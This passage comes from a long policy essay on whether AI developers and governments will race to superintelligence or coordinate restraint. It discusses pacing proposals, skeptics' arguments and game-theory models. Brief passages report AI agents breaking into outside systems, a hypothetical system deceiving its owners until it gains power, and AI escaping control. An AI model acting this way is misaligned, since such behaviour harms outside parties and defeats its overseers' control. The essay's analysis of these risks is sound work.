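Finally, a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

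A cap could still be useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, especially once companies have a reason to work around the cap. Halving the speed would be a large effect compared with the other proposals for the companies, but only if nobody cheated. A company can fake a bad score, so someone would need to watch the training itself, which Amodei wants embedded evaluators to do.

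### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which imagined the race in *AI 2027*, published an alternative scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

The scenario begins with a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway self-improvement. They regulate AI jointly, an arrangement that Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, calls the linchpin of the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Over the next decade, research slows down, companies have to be much more open about their work, and researchers use the time to work on alignment. The two governments also spread AI's power across more companies and countries, and try to keep every step reversible. No one builds superintelligence until after this period.

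Life would still change quickly during that decade. By the mid-2030s, only 8 percent of Americans would do paid work, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. That makes the deal easier to sell, because neither government would have to give up the economic benefits of AI to get the extra years. It could also make the deal harder to keep, since both countries would have very powerful AI and much to gain from cheating.

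Plan A would be level 4 on the scale. It is based on the view that people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it, as Axios reported when the plan came out.

They call it a recommendation, not a prediction, because they chose its events for being good, whereas in *AI 2027* they chose what seemed most likely to happen next. Lawfare calls the method "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work. This will probably expose any impossible step in a plan, but it can't show that two governments will want to take the first step. The authors think the plan is "plausible enough to aim for", which is compatible with the 5 to 20 percent chance they give to something like it.

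### What each of them claims

| Who | Is restraint desirable? | Is it feasible? | Is it likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Pacing is; a pause is not | Pacing is, with new laws; a pause is not | Gives no forecast |
| Altman and Brockman | Yes, shared limits on capability | Assume so, but leave the details open | Give no forecast |
| Kaplan | Yes | Not with perplexity as the only measure | Gives no forecast |
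| AI Futures Project | Yes, until 2040 | Plausibly | Probably not |

None of them says that coordinated restraint is likely, but other evidence supports a reasonable case that it is.

People who hold this view argue that only a few people would have to agree. The heads of four frontier companies say they want to slow down if the others do. If they mean it, they don't need to be convinced of the danger, only assured that the others will comply. Providing that assurance is still difficult, but evaluators and published measurements can help. Companies rarely share their loss curves, but OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs within about two weeks.

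The companies have also become more open to restraint. In January, Anthropic's Amodei still thought slowing down substantially was untenable. OpenAI set a target date for a fully autonomous researcher, then proposed limits on superintelligence just over a year later. Both companies moved as the evidence of danger became stronger, and there will be more evidence if the danger is real.

Amodei thinks that good practices can spread even without an agreement. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. It probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice compared with the value of a good hire, such as admitting evaluators, whereas a year's delay is a far larger sacrifice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s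 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work, and so encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

This argument is strong enough to treat limits among companies as a serious possibility. It is weaker for anything that needs the US or Chinese government to take part, because most of the people who have publicly changed their minds run companies.

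### Asking others to slow down is cheap

A skeptic would say that the executives' quick agreement with Amodei is weak evidence of what they will do, because they gave up nothing by agreeing. Each of them looks responsible and can keep building until everyone else has signed. They may even gain from a deal, because a cap would protect a leader's position and give a company that had fallen behind time to catch up.

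Some of what the companies did next went against their competitive interests. OpenAI's scores show competitors more clearly where it stands. Amodei is asking for a law that would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Both companies have also held back some work, and Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

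Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but if investors reward caution, companies sacrifice less by delaying briefly than it appears, and they are more likely to do it again.

The best evidence for the skeptic is that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted a 14-day wait for his own company. A company that only wanted to look careful and one that sincerely wanted to slow down but couldn't risk doing so alone would both do that, and Amodei says he is in the second position. The two would behave differently only if their rivals offered to accept the full wait as well.

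OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Those are the terms that would require a company to give something up.

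## The view that the danger or the race is overstated

Kokotajlo and Amodei disagree about whether anyone will slow down, but both think superintelligence may be close and could be catastrophic. Many well-informed people reject one of those premises. If they are right, the forecast would be wrong even if companies kept building as fast as they can.

### Huang's case against alarm

For most of 2026, Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia, was the most powerful person in the industry arguing that fear of AI does more harm than AI itself. He resigned on November 12, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

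Part of Jensen Huang's case is that constant pessimism scares people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He said this in January, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). In July, in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". He asked policymakers to consult more than one or two chief executives and not to restrict the technology because of scenarios that haven't happened.

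Huang went furthest in a September interview with CBS, when he put the chance that the world ends by 2030 at zero. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang considers safety a legitimate concern but mainly a matter of engineering. Huang wants companies to spend more on safety and verification, and the authorities to apply existing laws before Congress writes new ones. He also suspects that the companies asking for rules really want relief from the laws they already face. That suspicion is inconsistent with the bill Amodei outlined in November, which would not protect a company from lawsuits.

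Even if the chance is zero by 2030, it could be large by 2035, and a disaster that most people survive could still happen before 2030. Huang says the warnings aren't grounded in science, but a lack of proof isn't enough to make the probability zero. Nvidia also profits when its customers build faster. His argument about engineering is better, because engineers do make most technologies safer by using them and fixing what breaks. But this works only if the early failures are small enough to learn from.

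Even Huang leaves room for some restraint. He had earlier said that a company should pause or pace its work if it felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). In the CBS interview he said the industry should go as fast as it can, "but not faster than we should". That would permit level 1, with each company deciding for itself.

### AI as normal technology

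In a more careful argument, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his coauthor Sayash Kapoor compare AI to the industrial revolution in importance but expect its effects to spread gradually, as those of electricity did. Someone invents a method, companies turn it into products, a few people adopt them, and then everyone else has to reorganize their work. The later steps are slow, especially where mistakes can do serious harm, so a large jump in what models can do need not cause a sudden change in the world.

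They set this out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements showed which. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation won't remove most of the uncertainty.

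Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an organization would trust a dangerously misaligned system with important decisions, because the system would first have to do well at unimportant ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A more capable system might behave well until it had power, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and they expect better AI to help detect it.

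The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this argument because OpenAI's agents needed only access to computers to attack outside targets. Nobody had to trust them with important decisions. But people caught the agents, and OpenAI can retrain them, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict for systems at this level.

The essay also questions whether countries will race. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a reactor accident mostly hurts the country where it happens. Unsafe AI in hospitals or banks would likewise hurt the country that allowed it, which gives its government a reason to regulate. But this argument is about how countries use AI, and the essay acknowledges that the rhetoric of a US–China race is about developing models. The argument therefore leaves open whether companies will race to build superintelligence, and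 the harm from a superintelligence that escaped control would not stay in one country.

Narayanan updated his view in a September 2026 Substack post, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI was doing. He argued that handing tasks to AI doesn't imply faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a much better one in ever less time. Many software teams already had AI writing nearly all their code, but they shipped products only moderately faster and still needed people. Individual scientists have likewise become more productive, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hardest to specify, and he thinks this bottleneck helps them stay in control.

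He then said that AI improving itself without people is a more important and more tractable target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power used in training. Narayanan, a leading skeptic, and the head of Anthropic therefore both want to regulate self-improvement, though Narayanan doesn't think an intelligence explosion is near. His support matters for the forecast because a law aimed at self-improvement could win votes from people who find talk of extinction silly.

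The AI Futures Project thinks self-improvement makes the rest of the normal-technology argument irrelevant. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years and produce models that overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan partly grants the point. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote, he said his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement.

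So the two sides can test their disagreement by measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. The early results favored the skeptics. A commenter on Second Thoughts noted that, by the *AI 2027* team's own estimate, the speedup was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted for that point. METR's November report on Anthropic favors the other side. It found progress nearly twice as fast and attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with coding. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, shortly before selling shares to the public.

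Doubling the pace once leads to an explosion only if the faster progress produces still faster progress and neither chips nor good ideas run short. But a doubling is much more than the moderate gain Narayanan described in software companies, and it makes his position harder to defend than it was in September.

### Who gains from the warnings

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, distrusts the people giving the warnings. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. A large AI company can pay for lawyers and safety tests and survive a six-month wait for a license. A startup may not be able to, so a rule that costs both the same amount protects the larger company.

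Sacks objects in particular to requiring developers to get the federal government's permission to release models or sell chips. He acknowledged that Anthropic might want this for ideological reasons rather than to keep out competitors (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on what is in it, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). The law Amodei has since outlined would exempt most startups, but it could still make catching up harder for one of them.

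When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that a company worried about its unreleased models was free to hold them back. He told such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

He is right about level 1. Anthropic needed nobody's permission for its six-week delay. But holding back its own model doesn't stop a rival's, so a company that thinks the rival's model could also kill people has solved only part of the problem. At level 2, the companies may need permission because of competition law.

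Sacks also said that the companies' motives weren't purely altruistic, since they could owe enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He meant this as a criticism, but it is also a reason to expect some restraint, because a company that fears lawsuits may hold back a dangerous model whether or not it cares about humanity. This incentive is weakest for the worst outcomes, because a company can't lose more than it owns and no one would be left to sue it if humanity went extinct.

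Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, is also suspicious of Amodei but wants more government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. He still thinks commercial ambition takes priority, because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way.

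Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. Evaluators who depend on the AI company for access have no such power. If they earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, many will eventually apply to work there. If the company's funders pay them as much as those employees, they have a reason to keep the funders happy. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, which later collapsed in a fraud scandal.

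Amodei's November proposal addresses part of this by making evaluators compulsory, but it doesn't settle who pays them or where they work next. If Karpf is right about the evaluators, an agreement among companies would restrain those companies less than it appeared to, and anyone scoring level 2 should consider who is doing the evaluations.

Someone who distrusts the companies can therefore agree with Sacks, who would let each company decide for itself, or with Karpf, who would regulate them all. Neither conclusion depends on whether the warnings are true. Tobacco companies had a motive to deny that smoking was dangerous, and insurers have a motive to exaggerate the risk of fire, but both dangers are real.

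### Racing without believing the warnings

Garekar reports that Sacks has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, and Axios reports that Huang had unusual influence with it. President Trump called the warnings a hoax. If he and his advisers mean what they say, they may well keep pursuing superintelligence, but without believing it is dangerous. The forecast would then be wrong about them, even if it were right about Amodei and Altman.

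The distinction matters because a frightening enough demonstration might stop someone who thinks the danger is science fiction, but hearing more about the danger won't stop someone who already expects a catastrophe and continues because a rival is close. If disbelief is the main reason Washington hasn't acted, such a demonstration should raise the chance of binding limits more than it would if officials were already convinced.

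How much more evidence skeptics would need depends on why they are skeptical. Narayanan has said what would change his framework, and he already supports regulating one kind of AI development. Huang's public position hardened within weeks, although the most alarming evidence so far had emerged that summer. People whose wealth or policies depend on AI growing quickly will probably demand stronger evidence than others do, and it may come late.

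### Superintelligence in 2050

A different objection is that superintelligence is too far away for anyone to be racing to it now. The economist John Quiggin writes in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. The best survey evidence for long timelines comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events).

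Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked when artificial general intelligence would exist. To qualify, a commercially available system must meet two conditions:

- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
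- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, though medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

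This milestone is easier to reach than superintelligence in one way, because beating a good professional is easier than far exceeding the best. But it is harder in other ways, because the system must succeed in every occupation, be for sale, and be fairly cheap. A superintelligence that a company kept for its own research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, would not count, so superintelligence could arrive before the date these experts gave.

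On average, the experts gave an 11 percent chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as the rise of humans. Both they and the superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's importance since the previous summer.

### How forecasters have done

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, though the set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent represents five correct answers. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier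 benchmarks.

AI again advanced faster than experts forecast during the 2026 survey. The panel predicted the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the predicted increase had occurred with more than seven months left in the year.

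These misses don't prove that 2050 is wrong. A benchmark has clear questions and answers, but the institute's milestone includes jobs where it's hard to say what a correct answer would be. Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI, since measurable progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that only one of the forecasters it tracks moved to an earlier date in 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. By November, the *AI 2027* forecasters expected AI to beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026).

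Still, the experts who predict late dates have repeatedly underestimated AI progress in their short-term forecasts, and METR's estimate suggests that progress has since accelerated. A median of 2050 is probably too late, but nobody knows by how much, because the forecast errors are largest on the kind of task that is easiest to measure.

If the late dates are right, restraint has far more time to develop. Suppose the United States has a 5 percent chance each year of adopting lasting limits on development. The chance that it has them within two years, by 2028, is about 10 percent, and the chance within 24 years, by 2050, is about 71 percent. A race without limits would then be likely if superintelligence arrives in 2028 and unlikely if it arrives in 2050.

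The real annual chance of agreeing on limits won't stay constant. Legislators who expect superintelligence in 2050 have little reason to accept the drawbacks of limits in 2027. As chips and methods improve, more companies and countries will be able to build dangerous systems, and every new developer makes an agreement harder to reach.

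## Whether racing makes sense to someone who believes the danger

Racing to build superintelligence is harder to explain when people believe the warnings than when they think the warnings are a hoax. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, shows when racing is the best choice for someone who takes the danger seriously and when it isn't.

### A race among teams that all know the risk

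*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Every team knows that the winner's AI will work as intended with probability s and cause a disaster with probability 1 − s.

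A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. Capability and safety have the same units, so the second team can overtake a leader with safety s by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. The second team has two options:

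- It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e).
- It can overtake, which is worth almost s − D.

The second team does better by overtaking if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity is 1, the risk is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.2, the leader chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. The three cases differ only in enmity, which is how much the teams mind losing to each other. The technology, the lead and everyone's knowledge of the danger are the same.

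A small lead is dangerous in this model, and the leading American companies are at most a couple of months apart. But the model's units don't convert into months, so we can't use it to work out how much safety a two-month lead would provide.

The paper also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, with enmity set to 1.

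| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, while a leader that knows every team's capability takes risks whenever the second team is close. Extra teams usually add to the danger. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does, adding teams lowers the risk slightly because a weak team is less likely to win.

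By this reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic made the race more dangerous when they published measurements of their AI models. However, in the game-theoretic model behind this reasoning, teams choose only once, so they can't respond to what they learn by slowing down together, and one of them always builds the AI.

### When holding back becomes the better choice

Restraint is easier to study in a smaller example with invented numbers. Two developers, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to race or hold back. Each developer values winning safely at 1, its rival winning safely at 0.5, and a disaster at 0. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one races, that one wins. The risk of disaster is 5 percent even if both hold back, because they are still building AI, only more carefully.

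In Case A, the risk is 20 percent if one side races and 30 percent if both do. In Case B, the risks are 35 and 45 percent. Joint restraint is worth 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.7125, in both cases. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| What happens | Payoff in Case A | Payoff in Case B |
|---|---|---|
| You race and your rival holds back | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Both hold back | 0.7125 | 0.7125 |
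| Both race | 0.525 | 0.4125 |
| You hold back and your rival races | 0.40 | 0.325 |

In Case A, racing is your better choice whatever your rival does. It gets you 0.80 instead of 0.7125 if your rival holds back, and 0.525 instead of 0.40 if your rival races. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both race and get 0.525, although you could both have had 0.7125 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which you both accept a 30 percent chance of disaster instead of 5 percent despite fully understanding the danger.

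In Case B, you do better by holding back if you expect your rival to hold back, since 0.7125 is more than 0.65. If you expect your rival to race, you do better by racing too, since 0.4125 is more than 0.325. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, meaning neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

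One game changes into the other when racing alone is worth as much as joint restraint, which is worth 0.7125. If r is the risk when one side races, racing alone is worth 1 − r, so the two are equal when r is 28.75 percent.

Even above that threshold, each side needs some trust that the other will hold back. In Case B, holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks its rival is at least 58 percent likely to do the same. If the risks were 45 and 55 percent, a 28 percent chance would be enough. But if the risk from joint racing were high enough (above about 57 percent in Case B), each side would hold back even against a rival that raced.

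The threshold depends heavily on how much each side minds losing. If a rival's win is as bad as a disaster, the threshold rises from 28.75 to 52.5 percent. If a rival's win is worth 0.9, the threshold falls to just under 10 percent. So two leaders who see the same odds of catastrophe can reasonably make different decisions about whether to race.

Making AI somewhat safer can also backfire. If researchers lower the risks in Case B to 25 percent when one side races and 35 percent when both do, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Two sides that had been holding back would now race, and the risk would rise from 5 to 35 percent.

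*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, compares racing with a complete halt, in which nobody builds superintelligence and nobody gains or loses anything. If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing unopposed stops being worthwhile once the risk of extinction reaches 10 percent, because a 10 percent chance of losing 9 cancels out a 90 percent chance of gaining 1. If extinction is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, according to the post.

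The post responds to Hunter Ash's argument that AI can't be controlled like nuclear weapons. A country can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, but on the safety advocates' own view, building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that stopped would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheated and succeeded. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. In the post's model, that is true only if extinction is at most as bad as winning is good. The fear of losing doesn't change the threshold, because nobody loses while both sides have stopped, but it does raise how much trust each side needs before it stops.

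### The Manhattan Trap

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could last. He argued in 2024 that any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that the winner could dominate everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn this argument around. They accept two assumptions behind the case for an American race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous:

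- **War.** A decisive advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished.
- **Loss of control.** To get so far ahead of every other military, the AI would have to improve very fast, which leaves its developers little time to learn to control it. If they failed, they would face a system able to defeat their own army.
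- **Concentrated power.** The few people in control of the system would have a decisive advantage over their own country too. An American project meant to protect democracy could end it.

A state that raced would have to get past all three dangers. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the odds.

They conclude that states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will, so they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But that conclusion depends on payoffs they chose as an illustration. Case B is also a stag hunt, and there a state needs to see a 58 percent chance that its rival will hold back.

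Another of their examples shows why fear of AI may not be enough to stop a country from building superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. It will then build, because building seems less risky. It would hold back only if it became more afraid of AI or less afraid that China will build superintelligence.

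The argument about concentrated power gives citizens a reason to oppose a race, but it may not predict what governments will do, because the people who would control the system might see that power as a benefit. *The Manhattan Trap* addresses only governments that accept both of its assumptions. A government that expects AI to help its military only gradually, or doesn't believe AI could escape control, could race without contradiction.

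*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that developers willing to abandon safety may build superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could compete with a frontier company. Still, the chance that a reckless developer could win makes a race more dangerous than the average developer's caution would suggest, and it gives careful developers a reason not to stop unless others do too.

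In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) try to work out when restraint is stable by comparing the danger with the value of being first. In their model, the first country to succeed gets A and the second gets B. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so its gain, before counting the added danger, is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the shared harm from the added danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, joint restraint is stable. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, the gain is 1.8, so restraint is stable when c is above 1.8.

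Racing by both countries also stays stable in their model, however large the harm c is, because they count all the harm as soon as one country speeds up, so the other adds no danger by joining in. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a disaster cost far more than winning is worth. They assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the winner raced. For two equally capable states that each want to win outright and know fairly well who is likely to, their formulas give these results:

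| Cost of disaster, as a multiple of the value of winning | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if they trust each other, and race if they don't |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

When the states are less sure who would win, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the other races to catch up.

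Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because leaders increasingly see the danger. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. Most of their examples of government action are from 2023 and 2024, before the current American administration took office. Their evidence about experts and the public is more convincing than their evidence about the people who would have to agree to a pause.

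### A longer game

In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model to explain why. In the model, two companies improve their technology until each decides to stop for good, and every improvement adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

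If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the time the risk from another month's work outweighs the percentage it would add to profits. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may keep going until disaster is certain. They may also keep going if each suspects the other would never stop. When trust is low, they always race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational companies almost always stop. In between, either can happen.

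At moderate levels of trust, faster detection through better monitoring can make things worse before it makes them better, because each company loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) presents a second model, in which companies can slow down and later speed up again. A company that slows down gives up some growth in profits and avoids some risk. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is intermediate, they may race or slow down. If it is high, racing at full speed forever is no longer stable. In one intermediate example, a leader whose rival never slows down gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races, so it races, even though the difference is only 1.5 percent.

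In this second model, secret AI systems make a slowdown harder to maintain, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. That supports Amodei's case for embedded evaluators, who would see systems before release. Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous, because a company that knows a rival is close is tempted to cut corners. Their finding is compatible with Amodei's case, since a company can more easily keep its promise if it knows its rival has done the same.

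Countries that agree not to race may break the deal as superintelligence gets closer. In a repeated version of the RAND game, countries collect some benefits from AI in every round until one of them builds artificial general intelligence. When the prize for racing outweighs the danger, joint restraint is stable only if a country gains more in each round by holding back than by racing. If the chance that the next round is the last rises from 1 to 50 percent, that advantage has to be 99 times as large for restraint to remain stable. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that a danger that builds up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

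Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the rule that is best for them as a group, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down too, but by less.

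These numbers can't show whether the companies will race, because Gan's model assumes a race and estimates the losses from it. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project. He then adjusted how strongly companies respond to the prize until they put half of their computing power into research, the share he had assumed for racing companies.

### Where the assumptions fail

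In most of these models, everyone has the same estimate of the risk. Suppose instead that one side believes it is in Case A and the other believes it is in Case B. The side that believes in Case A races whatever the other does. If the other side knows this, it races too, because racing then gives it 0.4125 and holding back gives it 0.325. One skeptic with a good chance of winning can therefore make a believer race despite knowing the risks. If each of four company heads independently had an 80 percent chance of believing in Case B, all four would believe in it only 41 percent of the time. But they read the same evidence and influence one another, so agreement is probably more likely than that.

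Another common assumption is that only one developer can win. If several could share the benefits of superintelligence, being first would matter less. In the two-player example, raising the value of a rival's win from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the threshold for stable restraint from 28.75 to 14.5 percent. But Roussel and colleagues point out that one careful winner doesn't end the danger if the loser can still build its own superintelligence afterwards.

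The people who decide for a country or company may have interests of their own. A president who will leave office in two years may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term future, and a company head may fear being replaced. Personal hopes could matter too. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that, for someone who would otherwise die of old age, fast progress could mean living almost forever. The post's author doubted that government officials think this way but thought that company heads might.

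Real people also don't always play the best strategy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. This is weak evidence about company heads, because they have far more to lose, but it suggests that companies that fall behind may be the first to abandon restraint.

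The basic games also leave out contracts and laws, which can change the payoffs. In Case A, a penalty above 0.0875 for anyone who races would make joint restraint stable, and a penalty above 0.125 would make each side hold back even if the other raced. Sharing the winnings could also make joint restraint stable. If the winner had to pay the loser enough to make winning worth 0.85 and losing worth 0.65, racing while the other side held back would be worth 0.68, less than joint restraint. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model by Armstrong and colleagues to a related idea, in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits.

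Nobody can impose penalties on both the United States and China, so a deal between them would need another way to keep either side from gaining by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that if each side could check the other almost in real time, a cheater would have to do something decisive very quickly, perhaps within hours.

### What a forecaster can use

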